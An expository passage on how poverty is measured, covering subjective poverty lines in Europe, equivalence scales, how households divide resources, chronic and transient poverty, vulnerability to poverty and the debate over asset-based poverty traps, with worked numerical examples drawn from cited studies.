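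Suppose food is the only good, and that 20% of families spending $2 per person a day say their food is adequate, along with 50% of those spending $3 and 75% of those spending $4. The line is then $3, where a family is as likely to say yes as no. With several goods, the analyst has to find a total budget that covers the typical need for each one, and add something for spending the questions leave out. The lines for Jamaica and Nepal were much the same whichever way Pradhan and Ravallion handled that other spending.

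The overall poverty rates were also quite close to those from the usual independent "objective" lines. This suggests that the official standard in each country wasn't far from what people regarded as adequate. But the two methods gave noticeably different results for which regions and kinds of household were poor. If both methods found 30,000 poor families in a country with two provinces, but one put 20,000 of them in the north and the other put 20,000 in the south, the matching totals wouldn't help a minister decide where to build clinics.

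The disagreement could mean that the official line leaves out something the families know about, such as the cost of keeping warm in the mountains. It could also mean that people in one region are easier to satisfy. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from answers about adequacy, because those answers depend on both a family's circumstances and its standards.

### Subjective poverty in Europe

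Subjective poverty lines based on the minimum income question are usually higher than official ones. In 2019, the subjective line for a single adult in the EU averaged 50% above the official relative line of 60% of median income. It was only about three-quarters of the official line in Finland and the United Kingdom, but more than three times the official line in Greece, Romania and Bulgaria. The share of people counted as poor under the subjective line was 2% in Finland and around 80% in Bulgaria and Greece.

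A welfare office can't tell whom to help first from a rate of 80%, nor can it tell from the count of people below Britain's Minimum Income Standard. Another problem was that many households gave no figure. In the Netherlands the share was between 17% and 30%, depending on the year, and in the United Kingdom it was 46% in 2017.

Plačková and Želinský report in *Subjective Poverty Lines and the Youden Index* that the EU survey has not included the minimum income question since 2021. Interviewers still ask how easily a household makes ends meet, with six possible answers from "with great difficulty" to "very easily". Eurostat's *Subjective poverty statistics* (2023) defines people as subjectively poor if their household gives either of the two worst answers, and calls this more conservative than the older method.

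By this definition, 17.4% of people in the EU were subjectively poor in 2024, down from 19.1% in 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus subjective poverty rate drops nearly 38 per cent since 2015* (2025). The rate depends heavily on the cutoff: it would be 41.6% for 2024 if the definition also included households that make ends meet "with some difficulty", based on figures in Cyprus Mail's *Four in ten EU households face difficulty making ends meet* (2025).

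The subjective rate of 17.4% is close to the share of Europeans below the official relative line, which was 16.3% in the 2025 survey, according to The Brussels Times' *EU poverty risk rate rises to 16.3%, flash data suggest little relief*. But the gap between the two rates varies widely by country. In 2022 the subjective rate was higher than the relative one in 18 EU countries, mostly in the east and south, and lower in the other nine, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden.

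Bulgaria's subjective poverty rate was 37.4% in 2024, compared with 7.3% in Germany, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Records EU's Second-Highest Proportion of Subjectively Poor People in 2024*. Bulgaria's relative poverty rate, based on incomes in that year, was 21.7%, according to TPS-IL's *Bulgaria’s Poverty Rate Falls in 2025, But Remains Among EU’s Highest* (2026). The two rates differ because a Bulgarian can have more than 60% of a low median income and still be unable to pay the bills. When people say how well they make ends meet, they can also take account of debts and savings, which a comparison of incomes leaves out.

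Greece is harder to explain. Its subjective poverty rate was 66.8%, far above Bulgaria's, although Bulgaria is poorer. Many Greeks lost income and savings in the long slump after 2009, so they may have more debts to pay. They may also compare their lives with what they had before, or use the word "difficulty" more readily than Bulgarians do.

### From answers to an income line

Statisticians can still derive an income line from answers about making ends meet. They look for the income that best separates households that report difficulty from those that don't. A common criterion is the Youden index:

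J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of households in difficulty that fall below the line, and specificity is the share of the others that don't. Imagine 100 households, of which 20 report difficulty. If the line is 1,000 a month, 14 of those 20 fall below it and 64 of the other 80 are above it, so J is 0.70 + 0.80 − 1, or 0.50. Raising the line to 1,200 puts 17 of the 20 below it but leaves only 48 of the 80 above, so J falls to 0.45. The analyst would choose 1,000, which counts 30 households as poor, although only 20 reported difficulty, and misses six of those 20.

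Želinský, Ng and Mysíková (2020) applied the index to the EU's 2018 data in *Estimating subjective poverty lines with discrete information*. Compared with lines from the minimum income question, the resulting lines were typically higher in western countries and lower in eastern ones. The choice of question therefore changes how western and eastern countries compare, even when the same people answer both questions.

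The statistical technique also affects the result. Plačková and Želinský estimated lines for single adults in Czechia and Slovakia in five ways, and the levels differed considerably. They argue that this matters little for tracking poverty, because all five methods showed similar trends. In Slovakia, their preferred line also had a correlation of 0.95 with the official one, but any two lines that rise with wages and prices will be closely correlated over fifteen years. A government can use similar trends to tell whether strain is growing, but it needs a specific level to set benefits.

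### Do people mean the same thing by "enough"?

Greeks and Bulgarians with the same living standards might choose different answers because they have different ideas of what counts as difficulty. This is the main objection to subjective poverty rates, and researchers can test it by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary household. Survey researchers call the description a vignette. According to the World Bank's *Living Standards Measurement Study*, the approach came from the political scientist Gary King and others, who used vignettes to compare people's reports of their health and political influence.

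Suppose Amina and Rosa each place their own family on the third step of a ladder that runs from the poorest people at the bottom to the richest at the top. The interviewer then describes a family that has enough bread and potatoes but eats meat only on holidays. Amina puts this family on the second step and Rosa puts it on the fourth. Amina evidently thinks her own family is better off than this one, while Rosa thinks hers is worse off. A poverty rate based on the ladder would still count both women's families as poor or neither, because both are on the third step.

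*Can Subjective Questions on Economic Welfare Be Trusted?* (Ravallion, Himelein and Beegle, 2016) used vignettes in Tajikistan, Guatemala and Tanzania. It found that people rated welfare on widely differing scales, and concluded that this casts considerable doubt on what subjective poverty rates mean. But the differences caused only small biases in estimates of how subjective welfare varied with the household characteristics economists usually study. *Frame-of-Reference Bias in Subjective Welfare Regressions* (Beegle, Himelein and Ravallion, 2009), an earlier analysis of the Tajik data, had also found little bias in the relationship between people's economic position and how well off they said they were.

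These findings are compatible. If strict and lenient judges are as common among the rich as among the poor, the average answer still rises with income much as it would if everyone used the same scale. But the share of people who place themselves on the bottom two steps depends on how strictly they judge. Researchers can therefore use the answers to study whether illness or unemployment makes people feel poorer, but they have much less reason to trust the percentage of people who count as poor.

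The test assumes that respondents judge the imaginary family by the standard they apply to themselves, and that they all picture the same family. If a villager imagines that the family has a vegetable garden and a city-dweller imagines that it doesn't, they may choose different steps even though their scales are identical. The vignettes also tested ratings on a scale, so they don't directly show how much the same problem affects answers to the minimum income question. Naming a sum of money removes the ambiguity of a step on a ladder, but respondents can still disagree about what "make ends meet" includes, and unlike the groups that draw up Britain's Minimum Income Standard, they don't discuss it before answering.

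In Europe, large changes within one country are therefore more informative than the gap between Greece and Germany. In Cyprus, the subjective rate fell from 58.8% in 2015 to 20.8% in 2024. Cypriots' idea of difficulty may have shifted somewhat in those nine years, but only a very large shift could explain a fall of 38 percentage points.

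## Whose welfare does a household threshold measure?

When an interviewer asks how easily a household makes ends meet, one person usually answers for everyone in it. Similarly, most surveys of income and spending record what a household earns and buys, but not who benefits. A poverty rate is a share of people, so analysts have to turn each household's total into a figure for every member. To do this, they must decide how much more a large household needs than a small one, and how household members divide what they have.

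### Adjusting for household size

Four people who share a home need more food than someone living alone, but they don't need four kitchens. Young children eat less than adults. Economists account for these differences with an equivalence scale, a set of weights used to compare the incomes of households of different size and composition. They divide a household's income by the household's value on the scale and assign the result to each member.

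The World Bank's $3 line uses the simplest scale, the number of people in the household. Many international comparisons use the square root of that number instead. European statistical offices use the modified OECD scale, which counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child under 14 as 0.3.

The choice of equivalence scale can change which of two households counts as better off. Suppose a couple with two young children have 2,100 a month and a single adult has 700.

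| Scale | Family's value on the scale | Family's adjusted income | Single adult's adjusted income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person | 4 | 525 | 700 |
| Square root | 2 | 1,050 | 700 |
| Modified OECD | 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.1 | 1,000 | 700 |

The family is poorer on the per-person scale but the single adult is poorer on the other two, so a charity with one grant for the poorer household would choose a different recipient depending on which scale it used.

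Jolliffe and Tetteh-Baah (2022), in *Identifying the Poor*, describe a more general formula for a household's needs:

(A + pC)^h

Here A is the number of adults, C is the number of children, p is a child's needs as a share of an adult's, and h sets how quickly needs grow with household size. The per-person scale sets both p and h to 1. The square-root scale keeps p at 1 and sets h to 0.5.

The right value of h depends on how much of a household's spending goes on things its members can share. Suppose a family of four spends $12 a day, $8 of it on food, clothes and other things only one person can use, and $4 on rent and lighting. Each person gets an average of $2 worth of private goods and the use of all $4 worth of shared ones, for a total of $6. Dividing $12 by two, the square root of four, gives the same result. If the family spent everything on food, each person would get an average of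 $3 worth, and the per-person scale would be right.

The Bank chose the per-person method when households in most poor countries spent a very large part of their budgets on food. In a 2023 presentation, Jolliffe and Tetteh Baah reported that food's share of low-income countries' economies had fallen from about 49% in 2005 to 37% in 2017. They used the split between private and shared spending to estimate that h averages 0.54 in low-income countries and 0.47 in high-income ones, so the square root is a fair approximation. However, Calvi, Penglase and colleagues found substantial savings from living together in Mexico but not in Bangladesh, which suggests that one scale may not suit both countries.

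### What the scale does to the global count

Jolliffe and Tetteh-Baah applied the square-root scale to surveys from 162 countries, with 2017 as the reference year. The scale gives a higher figure to everyone who doesn't live alone, so with the Bank's line at the time, $1.90 a day, far fewer people would have counted as poor. They therefore raised the line to $4.47, which kept the poverty rate at 11.6%. The two methods imply different thresholds for what a whole household consumes in a day:

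| People in household | Per-person method | Square-root method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.90 | $4.47 |
| 2 | $3.80 | $6.32 |
| 4 | $7.60 | $8.94 |
| 6 | $11.40 | $10.95 |
| 9 | $17.10 | $13.41 |

A widow living alone on $3 a day becomes poor under the square-root method, while a family of nine on $15 stops being poor.

Both methods count 683 million poor people, but not all the same people. About 135 million people stopped counting as poor and another 135 million started to, so 270 million changed status, equal to 40% of the number counted as poor. The regional pattern changed much less. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 68 million people left the count and 43 million joined it, a net fall of about 25 million. The region still had by far the highest poverty rate. The choice of scale therefore matters more for deciding which families to help than for comparing regions.

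Jolliffe and Tetteh-Baah argue that the square-root method is better at identifying the poor, because poverty measured that way is more closely associated with illiteracy, little schooling, few assets and a lack of electricity. This held in all 32 of their comparisons at the $1.90 line and in 25 of 32 at $3.20. But these associations don't settle which method is better. An electricity connection serves the whole household, however many people live there, so it doesn't show whether there is enough food for nine.

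Their data didn't include people's ages, so they couldn't test whether the change makes children or old people look poorer. In principle, the per-person scale makes children look poorer, because they often live in large households, and makes old people who live alone look better off. *New estimates of extreme poverty for children* (2016) found that 19.5% of children in 89 countries lived on less than $1.90 a day, compared with 9.2% of adults, and that children remained poorer under all reasonable scales. In *Who is poorer?*, Evans and Palacios reported that old people were less poor than children in 98% of the countries they sampled, and that moderate changes to the scale moved that figure by only four percentage points.

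### Why spending can't settle the scale

Economists have often tried to estimate equivalence scales from what families buy. If a couple with a baby spend the same share of their monthly budget of 1,300 on food as a childless couple with a budget of 1,000, an analyst might conclude that the two couples are equally well off and that a baby raises a couple's needs by 30%.

Robert Pollak and Terence Wales objected in 1979, in *Welfare Comparisons and Equivalence Scales*, that spending data can't support this conclusion. What parents buy shows which goods they prefer, given the children they have. It doesn't show whether they would rather have the baby and less money to spend on themselves, or no baby and more. Suppose the parents' welfare is

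U = ln(x / m) + k

where x is their total spending, m is 1.3 to reflect the material cost of the baby, and k is whatever the baby adds to their lives apart from that cost. Nothing they can buy changes k, so they buy the same things whatever its value. If k is zero, they need 30% more money to be as well off as they were before. If k is about 0.26, the logarithm of 1.3, they need no extra money at all. Their spending is consistent with either.

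Bradbury takes the objection further in *The welfare interpretation of consumer equivalence scales*. If parents choose to have a child, they presumably prefer life with the child to life without one, even though the same money must support more people. He argues that this makes it meaningless to treat an equivalence scale as a comparison of welfare.

A government can answer that it wants to compare material living standards, not how much parents enjoy their children. Children also don't choose the size of their family. These are good reasons to use a scale, but spending data can't supply the weights. Somebody has to judge what a child needs, as the groups behind Britain's Minimum Income Standard do when they draw up separate budgets for different types of household.

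Martin Browning, Pierre-André Chiappori and Arthur Lewbel instead ask how much a married woman would have to spend if she lived alone to be as satisfied with her consumption as she is now. This compares her with herself, which avoids comparing a household's welfare with a single person's, and it deliberately leaves out the value of company. But the answer depends on how much of the household's consumption is hers.

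### How families divide what they have

All three scales assume that everyone in a household has the same standard of living, so a woman can't be counted as poor unless her husband is too. Economists justified this with older models that treated a family as one person with a single set of preferences. Bargaining models instead give each adult their own preferences, and the outcome may depend on who controls the money.

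In the late 1970s, the British government replaced a tax allowance, which had mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit for mothers. If couples pooled all their money, the change shouldn't have affected what they bought. But Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that families began spending more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's.

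In economics, a person's resource share is the fraction of their household's consumption that they receive. Recording who eats and uses what is difficult and expensive, according to IZA World of Labor's *Measuring poverty within the household*. *Children's Resources in Collective Households* (Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur, 2013) showed how to infer the shares from spending on goods that only one kind of person uses. Clothing is the usual choice, because many surveys record spending on men's, women's and children's clothes separately.

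They assume that the fraction of her own resources a woman spends on clothes depends on how much she has:

w = a + b ln(ηC)

C is what the household spends on private goods, η is her resource share, a reflects her taste for clothes, and b is how fast the fraction changes as she gets richer. The survey shows her clothes as a fraction of the whole household's budget, which is η times as large:

W = η × [a + b ln(ηC)]

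Each person's W changes at the rate ηb as ln C rises, where η is that person's resource share. If b is the same for men, women and children, their resource shares are proportional to their rates.

Suppose that when the budget of a couple with two children doubles, the fraction spent on the man's clothes rises by 0.8 percentage points, the woman's by 0.6 and the children's by 0.6 in total. The man's resource share is then 0.8 out of 2.0, or 40%, the woman's is 30% and each child's is 15%. If the woman likes clothes more than the man does, that affects a but not b, so it doesn't distort the result.

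If this family has $12 a day to spend on private goods, the man gets $4.80, the woman $3.60 and each child $1.80. Suppose a child needs 60% as much as an adult, and $12 is just enough if each adult gets $3.75 and each child $2.25. The family is exactly at the line, but the woman and both children get less than they need.

Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur applied the method to Malawi and found that each child's share was smaller in larger families and that standard measures understated child poverty. In *Measuring individual poverty within households*, Bose-Duker, Gaddis and colleagues also found that the per-person method understated poverty in Malawi, Albania, Bangladesh and Bulgaria, particularly among women and children.

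The assumption that b is the same for everyone is strong. If men buy smarter clothes as the family gets richer but children's clothes stay much the same, the method will overstate the men's share. Researchers tested the assumption in Bangladesh, using rare data on what each person consumed, and it held reasonably well for clothing. It may not hold as well in other countries, such as Peru, where families may buy clothes differently.

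### Poverty among women, men and children

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Child Poverty in Consumption* (Aminjonov, Bargain and Colacce, 2025) is the widest application of the method so far, using surveys from 45 mostly low- and middle-income countries. In households with at least one man, one woman and one child, women received about 19% less than men on average. The gap in men's favour was statistically significant in 23 countries, while in Mexico and Panama women received significantly more.

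At a line of $3.20 a day, these shares imply very different poverty rates for people in the same households. The children's rate depends heavily on how much a child needs:

| Group | Average poverty rate |
|---|---|
| Men | 18.5% |
| Women | 29.5% |
| Children, if they need as much as adults | 74.5% |
| Children, if they need 60% as much | 59.8% |
| Children, if they need 45% as much | 49.5% |
| Children, if they need 30% as much | 34.6% |

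Siblings can also pass on clothes and share toys. If a child needs 45% as much as an adult and siblings share a great deal, the average gap between children and women disappears. The evidence that women are poorer than men is much firmer than the evidence that children are poorer than women, because comparing adults doesn't require a guess about children's needs.

Even so, a programme that helps only poor households could miss many poor children. With needs at 45% and no sharing between siblings, 23% of all children were poor but lived in households that weren't poor by the per-person measure. With enough sharing to minimise the gap between children and women, the figure was 11%. Without sharing, the figure for men was almost zero.

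Aminjonov and colleagues checked their estimates against data on wasting, or low weight for height, in children. Among households in seven countries, when each child's share of resources was ten percentage points higher, the wasting rate was about 0.8 points lower, after adjusting for household poverty. This supports the method only modestly, because resource shares and household poverty together explained just over 1% of the variation in wasting.

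In *How many children, men, and women are living in poverty globally?*, World Bank researchers Tetteh-Baah, Jolliffe and colleagues (2026) extended these estimates to the rest of the world. They trained a machine-learning model on the 45 countries, then used data such as women's incomes and employment to predict how families elsewhere divide their resources. They also allowed for shared goods and set the needs of a child under 14 at 60% of an adult's. As in the earlier study of household size, they adjusted the line to keep the overall poverty rate the same, at 11% for 2024.

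| Group | Extreme poverty rate, per-person method | Extreme poverty rate, adjusted method |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 9% | 12% |
| Men | 8% | 9% |
| Children | 21% | 15% |

By the adjusted method, 39% of the 802 million extremely poor people were women, 30% were men and 31% were children. There were 74 million more poor women than poor men. The per-person method shows almost no difference between the sexes because it assumes that husbands and wives consume the same amount.

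The estimates are more reliable for some regions than for others. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the original 45-country study covered 21 countries with 70% of the region's population. In East Asia and the Pacific, it covered two countries with 0.2%, so nearly all the estimates there are predictions. When Tetteh-Baah and colleagues tested the model on countries whose data hadn't been used to fit it, it explained about half of the variation in the ratio between women's and men's shares. They also applied one ratio to all the households in a country, although rich and poor families may share resources differently.

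### Hunger in households that aren't poor

Nutrition surveys measure individuals directly, so they don't depend on a model of how families share resources. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2019), in *Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children Are Not Found in Poor Households*, compared the weight and height of women and children in 30 African countries with their households' wealth. About three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest 20% of households, and about half lived outside the poorest 40%.

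About 75% of undernourished people live outside the poorest fifth, only slightly less than the 80% expected if undernutrition had nothing to do with wealth. A food programme that reached everyone in the poorest fifth would therefore reach about 25% of the undernourished, compared with 20% for a programme that covered a random fifth of the population.

Unequal sharing is only part of the explanation. Dirty water and infections can make a child thin even if she gets her fair share of food, and they affect better-off households too. An undernourished girl in such a household may need a clinic or a sewer more than a cash transfer. Either way, a household's consumption is a poor guide to which children are undernourished, and health workers can identify these children more reliably by weighing and measuring them.

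### The extra costs of disability

An equivalence scale usually adjusts for the number and ages of people in a household, but not for their health. In Sen's example, a wheelchair user needs more money than a neighbour to live equally well. If their incomes are the same, the wheelchair user therefore looks no poorer than the neighbour.

Zaidi and Burchardt (2005), in *Comparing Incomes When Needs Differ*, estimated the extra costs of disability by comparing the living standards of households with and without a disabled member. An analyst can measure living standards by what a household owns or whether it can save, and then estimate

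S = a ln Y + bD

where S is the standard of living, Y is income, and D is 1 if somebody in the household is disabled and 0 if not. The value of b is negative, because disability lowers the standard of living at a given income. To reach the same S as other households, a household with a disabled member needs exp(−b/a) times their income. If a is 2 and b is −0.5, that is exp(0.25), or 1.28 times as much.

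Goodman, Morris and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *The Extra Costs Associated with Living with a Disability in the United States*. They found that a household with a disabled adult needs 28% more income on average, or $17,690 a year for a household with the median income. If the poverty line for a single adult is 1,000 a month, a disabled woman on 1,200 is not officially poor. But if her extra costs are average, she lives about as well as a non-disabled woman on 940.

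Individual costs vary greatly around the average, which covers both people with mild hearing loss and people who need care all day. The method also detects only the costs that people pay. A man who can't afford the wheelchair he needs spends his money on other things, so his household may look no worse off than its neighbours even though he can't leave the house.

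## Is someone above the line this year out of poverty?

Some people may be poor every year, while many others are poor only in bad years, when a harvest fails or a job ends. Statistical offices often interview different households in each round of a survey, so they can't tell lasting poverty from temporary poverty, as the World Bank economist Azevedo (2016) explains. If the poverty rate is 20% two years running, the same fifth of the population may have been poor in both years, or a different fifth may have been poor in each. To find out which, researchers need a panel, a survey that returns to the same households.

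### Chronic and transient poverty

In *Transient poverty in rural China* (1996), Jalan and Ravallion used panel data to divide poverty into two parts. Chronic poverty is what would remain if each person consumed their own average amount every year. Transient poverty is the rest, which exists only because consumption varies from year to year. They measured both with the squared poverty gap, which gives extra weight to large shortfalls.

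With a line of 3, three people's poverty over four years works out like this:

| Person | Consumption each year | Average | Total poverty | Chronic | Transient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lina | 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.5 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Omar | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Tariq | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 2.5 | 0.222 | 0.028 | 0.194 |

Lina is a third below the line in each of her two bad years. The square of that gap is 0.111, which averages to 0.056 over the four years. Her average consumption is above the line of 3, so all of her poverty is transient. Omar is a sixth below the line every year, so his average squared gap is 0.028, and all of his poverty is chronic. Lina and Omar would be equally poor by the ordinary poverty gap, at 0.167 each, but her poverty is twice his by the squared gap.

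Jalan and Ravallion followed 5,000 households in rural China for six years and found that half of the squared poverty gap was transient. The chronically poorest had little transient poverty, while people near the poverty line had a lot.

This affects the cost of helping people. A government that tops everyone up to 3 each year spends 2 on Lina and 2 on Omar over the four years. If its only aim is to end chronic poverty, it spends twice as much as it needs to. In rural China, targeting by current consumption alone would have tripled the cost, which strengthened the case for untargeted payments. The money spent on Lina isn't wasted, though, because she goes short every other year.

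Omar needs higher earnings, while Lina might need only savings or crop insurance. But Jalan and Ravallion concluded that higher and more secure farm yields, along with more education and equipment, would reduce both kinds of poverty. They qualified this in a later paper. The usual causes of poverty explained transient poverty less well than chronic poverty, according to Jalan and Ravallion (2000), in *Is transient poverty different?*

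Because chronic poverty is measured by an average, a woman on 2, 2, 2 and 7 over four years has none, since her average is 3.25, even though she is poor for the first three years. She could have had enough every year only by borrowing against the fourth year's windfall, which she may not have known was coming.

### How much of the movement is real?

Panel surveys show a lot of movement across the line. In rural China, almost a third of people from ethnic minorities were poor at some point between 2000 and 2002, and the share among the majority was about half that, according to *Temporary and persistent poverty among ethnic minorities and the majority* (2008). Some of the apparent movement in any panel is measurement error, because people misremember what they spent.

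Suppose 100 families always consume 2.90, just below the poverty line, and 100 always consume 3.10, just above it. A survey records each family's consumption as either 0.30 too high or 0.30 too low, with equal chance. The recorded poverty rate is about 50%, which is correct. But when the interviewers return a year later, about half of the families appear to have crossed the line, although none has.

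It is hard to tell how large this problem is in real data. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) tracked the possessions of very poor households in Bangladesh. Among households that received no help, those whose recorded assets grew 10% more than others' between 2007 and 2009 typically lost about 4.4% relative to the others over the next two years. The loss would have been 5% if assets had never changed and each survey had made fresh random errors. But it would also have been 5% if the gains were real windfalls that families soon spent, so the 4.4% figure is consistent with a lot of survey error but doesn't prove it.

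Errors of this kind look like fluctuations in consumption, so they inflate estimates of transient poverty. A short panel leads to underestimates. With only one year of data, all poverty looks chronic, because that year's consumption is also the average. *Chronic and Transient Poverty* (2006), another analysis of Chinese data, provides corrections for panels with few survey rounds.

### Poverty within the year

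Consumption also varies from month to month. A farmer who goes short for the four months before each harvest isn't poor by the conventional measure if she consumes enough in the other eight to bring her annual average above the line.

The economists Joshua Merfeld and Jonathan Morduch propose a measure called the timecount, which would treat her as poor for a third of the year. Their paper *Poverty at Higher Frequency* (2024) finds that many official poverty rates already work roughly like this in low- and middle-income countries that follow expert guidelines for collecting the data. Interviewers usually ask about the past week or month and spread their visits over the year. If they visit 120 farmers like her, ten each month, they reach 40 of them in the lean season and report a poverty rate of 33%, while the rate based on annual consumption is zero.

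Merfeld and Morduch report that in monthly records from rural India, the timecount was 28% higher than the conventional headcount and better at predicting children's health. That is a good reason to count the lean months, since a child can go hungry in the month before harvest even if the family's annual average is high. But counting them also means that a country's poverty rate can fall because families have found better ways to store grain or borrow, even if they consume no more over the year.

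### The risk of falling below the line

Panels describe the past, but a government that wants to prevent poverty needs to know who is likely to be poor next year. Chaudhuri, Jalan and Suryahadi (2002), in *Assessing household vulnerability to poverty from cross-sectional data*, define vulnerability as the risk, judged in advance, that a household will be below the line, whether or not it is poor now. If the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution, this risk is

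v = Φ[(ln z − μ) / σ]

where z is the line, μ is the household's expected log consumption, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below the value in brackets. For a line of 3, an expected log consumption of ln 4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the bracket is −0.72 and the risk is about 24%. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the risk is only about 8%.

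Estimating σ properly requires several years of data on each household. When analysts have only one survey, they can measure how much consumption varies among similar households, such as those of landless labourers with little schooling, and assume that each household's consumption varies that much over time. This method counts lasting differences between households as risk. It can also miss the effect of a drought or recession, because these affect everyone in the same year.

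A more basic problem is that poor people can score better on this measure when they face more risk. If the poverty line is 3, someone certain to consume 2.5 has a vulnerability of 100%. If she has an even chance of consuming 1 or 4, her average is still 2.5 but her vulnerability falls to 50%, even though she may now starve. Ligon and Schechter point out in *Measuring Vulnerability* (2003) that a policymaker could lower the expected poverty headcount by exposing poor households to as much risk as possible.

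They measure the loss of welfare instead:

V = U(z) − E[U(c)]

U turns consumption into welfare, with each extra unit worth less than the one before, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. In their application they used a form equivalent to U(c) = −1/c. A guaranteed consumption of 2.5 then gives a V of 0.067, while the gamble between 1 and 4 gives 0.292. The difference of 0.225 is due to risk alone.

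Ligon and Schechter applied the measure to monthly food spending by 2,287 Bulgarian households in 1994, during a major restructuring of the economy. They estimated that the average household's welfare was 19.7% lower than it would have been if everyone had consumed the same amount with no risk. Low average consumption accounted for 10.8 percentage points of this and shocks to the whole economy for 2.6. Changes in a household's own income, employment or number of pensioners accounted for only 0.15 points. The other 6.1 points were unexplained.

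They concluded that poverty and risk mattered about equally, but this depends on how the unexplained part is treated. Risk makes up 45% of the total if the unexplained part is all risk, and about a fifth if it is all measurement error. "Poverty" here also means consuming less than the average household, which is a much higher standard than most poverty lines. The finding about economy-wide shocks is firmer. It matters in practice because neighbours can lend to a family whose breadwinner falls ill, but not when everyone's income drops at once.

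### A line for being secure

Governments can also use the risk of poverty to set a second, higher line. *A vulnerability approach to the definition of the middle class* (Lopez-Calva and Ortiz-Juarez, 2014) used panel data to find the income at which people have only a 10% chance of falling into poverty, which is about the average share of people who had fallen into poverty in Latin American countries. It counted people with incomes above this line as middle class.

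With a line of 3, a standard deviation of 0.4 and an acceptable risk of 10%, the formula above puts this higher line at about 5.0. Lowering the acceptable risk to 5% raises it to 5.8. If the acceptable risk stays at 10% but incomes are less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.6, it rises to 6.5. Unemployment insurance could therefore lower the higher line by making incomes more stable, without raising anyone's usual income. The acceptable risk is a choice and can't be determined by a survey.

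A single secure line also groups people just above poverty with people who are nearly safe. *Degrees of vulnerability to poverty* (Prieto Suarez, 2024) therefore uses two lines for Chile to divide people who aren't poor by whether their risk of falling into poverty is high, moderate or low. Lopez-Calva and Ortiz-Juarez's line was $10 a day in 2005 PPP dollars, and in 2018 the World Bank updated its version for upper-middle-income countries to $13 a day in 2011 PPP dollars, according to Prieto Suarez.

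Many people above the poverty line can still be at risk of falling below it. In *Quantifying vulnerability to poverty*, Pritchett, Suryahadi and Sumarto (2000) set a line for Indonesia that put 20% of households in poverty, and found that 30 to 50% were vulnerable. They counted a household as vulnerable if it had at least an even chance of being poor at least once in the near future. That chance rises sharply as the period gets longer. Someone with a 24% risk each year has about a 55% chance of at least one poor year in three, if the years are independent.

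### Thresholds in assets

A family's assets may be a better guide than its consumption to whether it will stay above the line. In a 2006 article, Michael Carter and Christopher Barrett distinguished families whose assets normally earn enough to keep them above the line from those who are above it by luck. A landless family may escape poverty for a year because a relative sends money, and one that owns two cows may fall below the line for a year if a cow gets sick.

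Carter and Barrett also described a poverty trap, in which families below some level of assets can't build them up. It can arise when better-paid work requires something that nobody can buy a fraction of, such as a cow, and poor people can't borrow. A family's assets next year are

Kₜ₊₁ = s × Y(Kₜ) + (1 − δ) × Kₜ

where K is the family's assets, Y is what it earns with them, s is the share of earnings it saves, and δ is the share of assets that wears out or dies each year.

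Imagine that families save 10% of their earnings and lose 20% of their assets each year. Those with assets below 500 earn 600 from casual labour, and those with 500 or more earn 1,200 from livestock. A family with assets of 300 saves 60 and loses 60, so its assets stay at 300. If a charity gives it 150, its assets rise to 450, but they shrink to 420 the next year and eventually return to 300. If the charity gives it 250 instead, its assets rise to 550, grow to 560 the next year and eventually reach 600. A single gift can thus have a permanent effect, but only if it is large enough.

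Balboni and colleagues looked for such a threshold in a programme run by BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity. In 2007 BRAC offered very poor women in 20 randomly chosen areas a choice of assets worth about 490 PPP dollars, along with training and temporary help with living costs. Of those eligible, 91% chose a cow. Another 20 areas had to wait, and the researchers followed the households until 2018.

Balboni and colleagues put the threshold at $504, slightly above the $488 price of a typical cow. About two-thirds of the women who received help were above it once they had their cow, and the rest fell short by about $16, roughly the price of a cart or a shed. Over the next four years, households above the threshold increased their assets by 16% on average, while those below lost 14%. By 2018 the gap in assets between the two groups had grown by more than $500. They suggest that a woman with a cart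 could sell milk at distant markets and reinvest the money, while a woman without one couldn't earn enough to keep her cow healthy.

### Doubts about the threshold

Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, looked for a similar threshold in seven comparable programmes, in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and elsewhere in Bangladesh. They found no persuasive evidence of one in any programme. They then reanalysed the original data and raised two objections.

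Whether poor households appear to be sliding back can depend on how their assets are measured. Balboni and colleagues used logarithms to study growth rates, but 8.4% of households reported having no assets after four years, and zero has no logarithm. They therefore used ln(assets/1,000 + 1), with assets in taka, the Bangladeshi currency. If one household falls from 10,000 taka to nothing and another rises from 10,000 to 40,000, their average doubles in taka but falls from 2.40 to 1.86 on this logarithmic scale. If we divide by 10,000 instead of 1,000, the average rises from 0.69 to 0.80. When Karlan and colleagues used plain taka, assets grew on average at every starting level, so no group appeared to be sliding back.

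The other objection is more damaging. BRAC chose at random which areas got help, but not which women started with a cart. The researchers also valued each cow at the local price, and nearly half of the households lived where a cow alone cost more than the threshold. Of the 1,549 households that reported owning nothing beforehand, 769 ended up above the threshold and 780 below it, purely because of where they lived. Places with expensive cows were generally richer and suffered less from river erosion. Of the households below the threshold, 83% lived in areas with erosion, compared with 46% of those above it. Even among families that received no cow, assets grew faster where cows were expensive.

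In their reply, *Why do people stay poor?*, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) accept that the shape of an average growth curve can't prove that a poverty trap exists. If skilled farmers prosper and unskilled ones decline wherever they start, and the unskilled are common among the poorest, the average curve will appear to show a threshold that no individual faces. They explain that the calculations conflict because those in taka describe the average household, while those in logarithms describe something closer to the median one. They still maintain that some households were trapped, because the paths of those above and below the threshold kept diverging for eleven years, but they can't say which ones.

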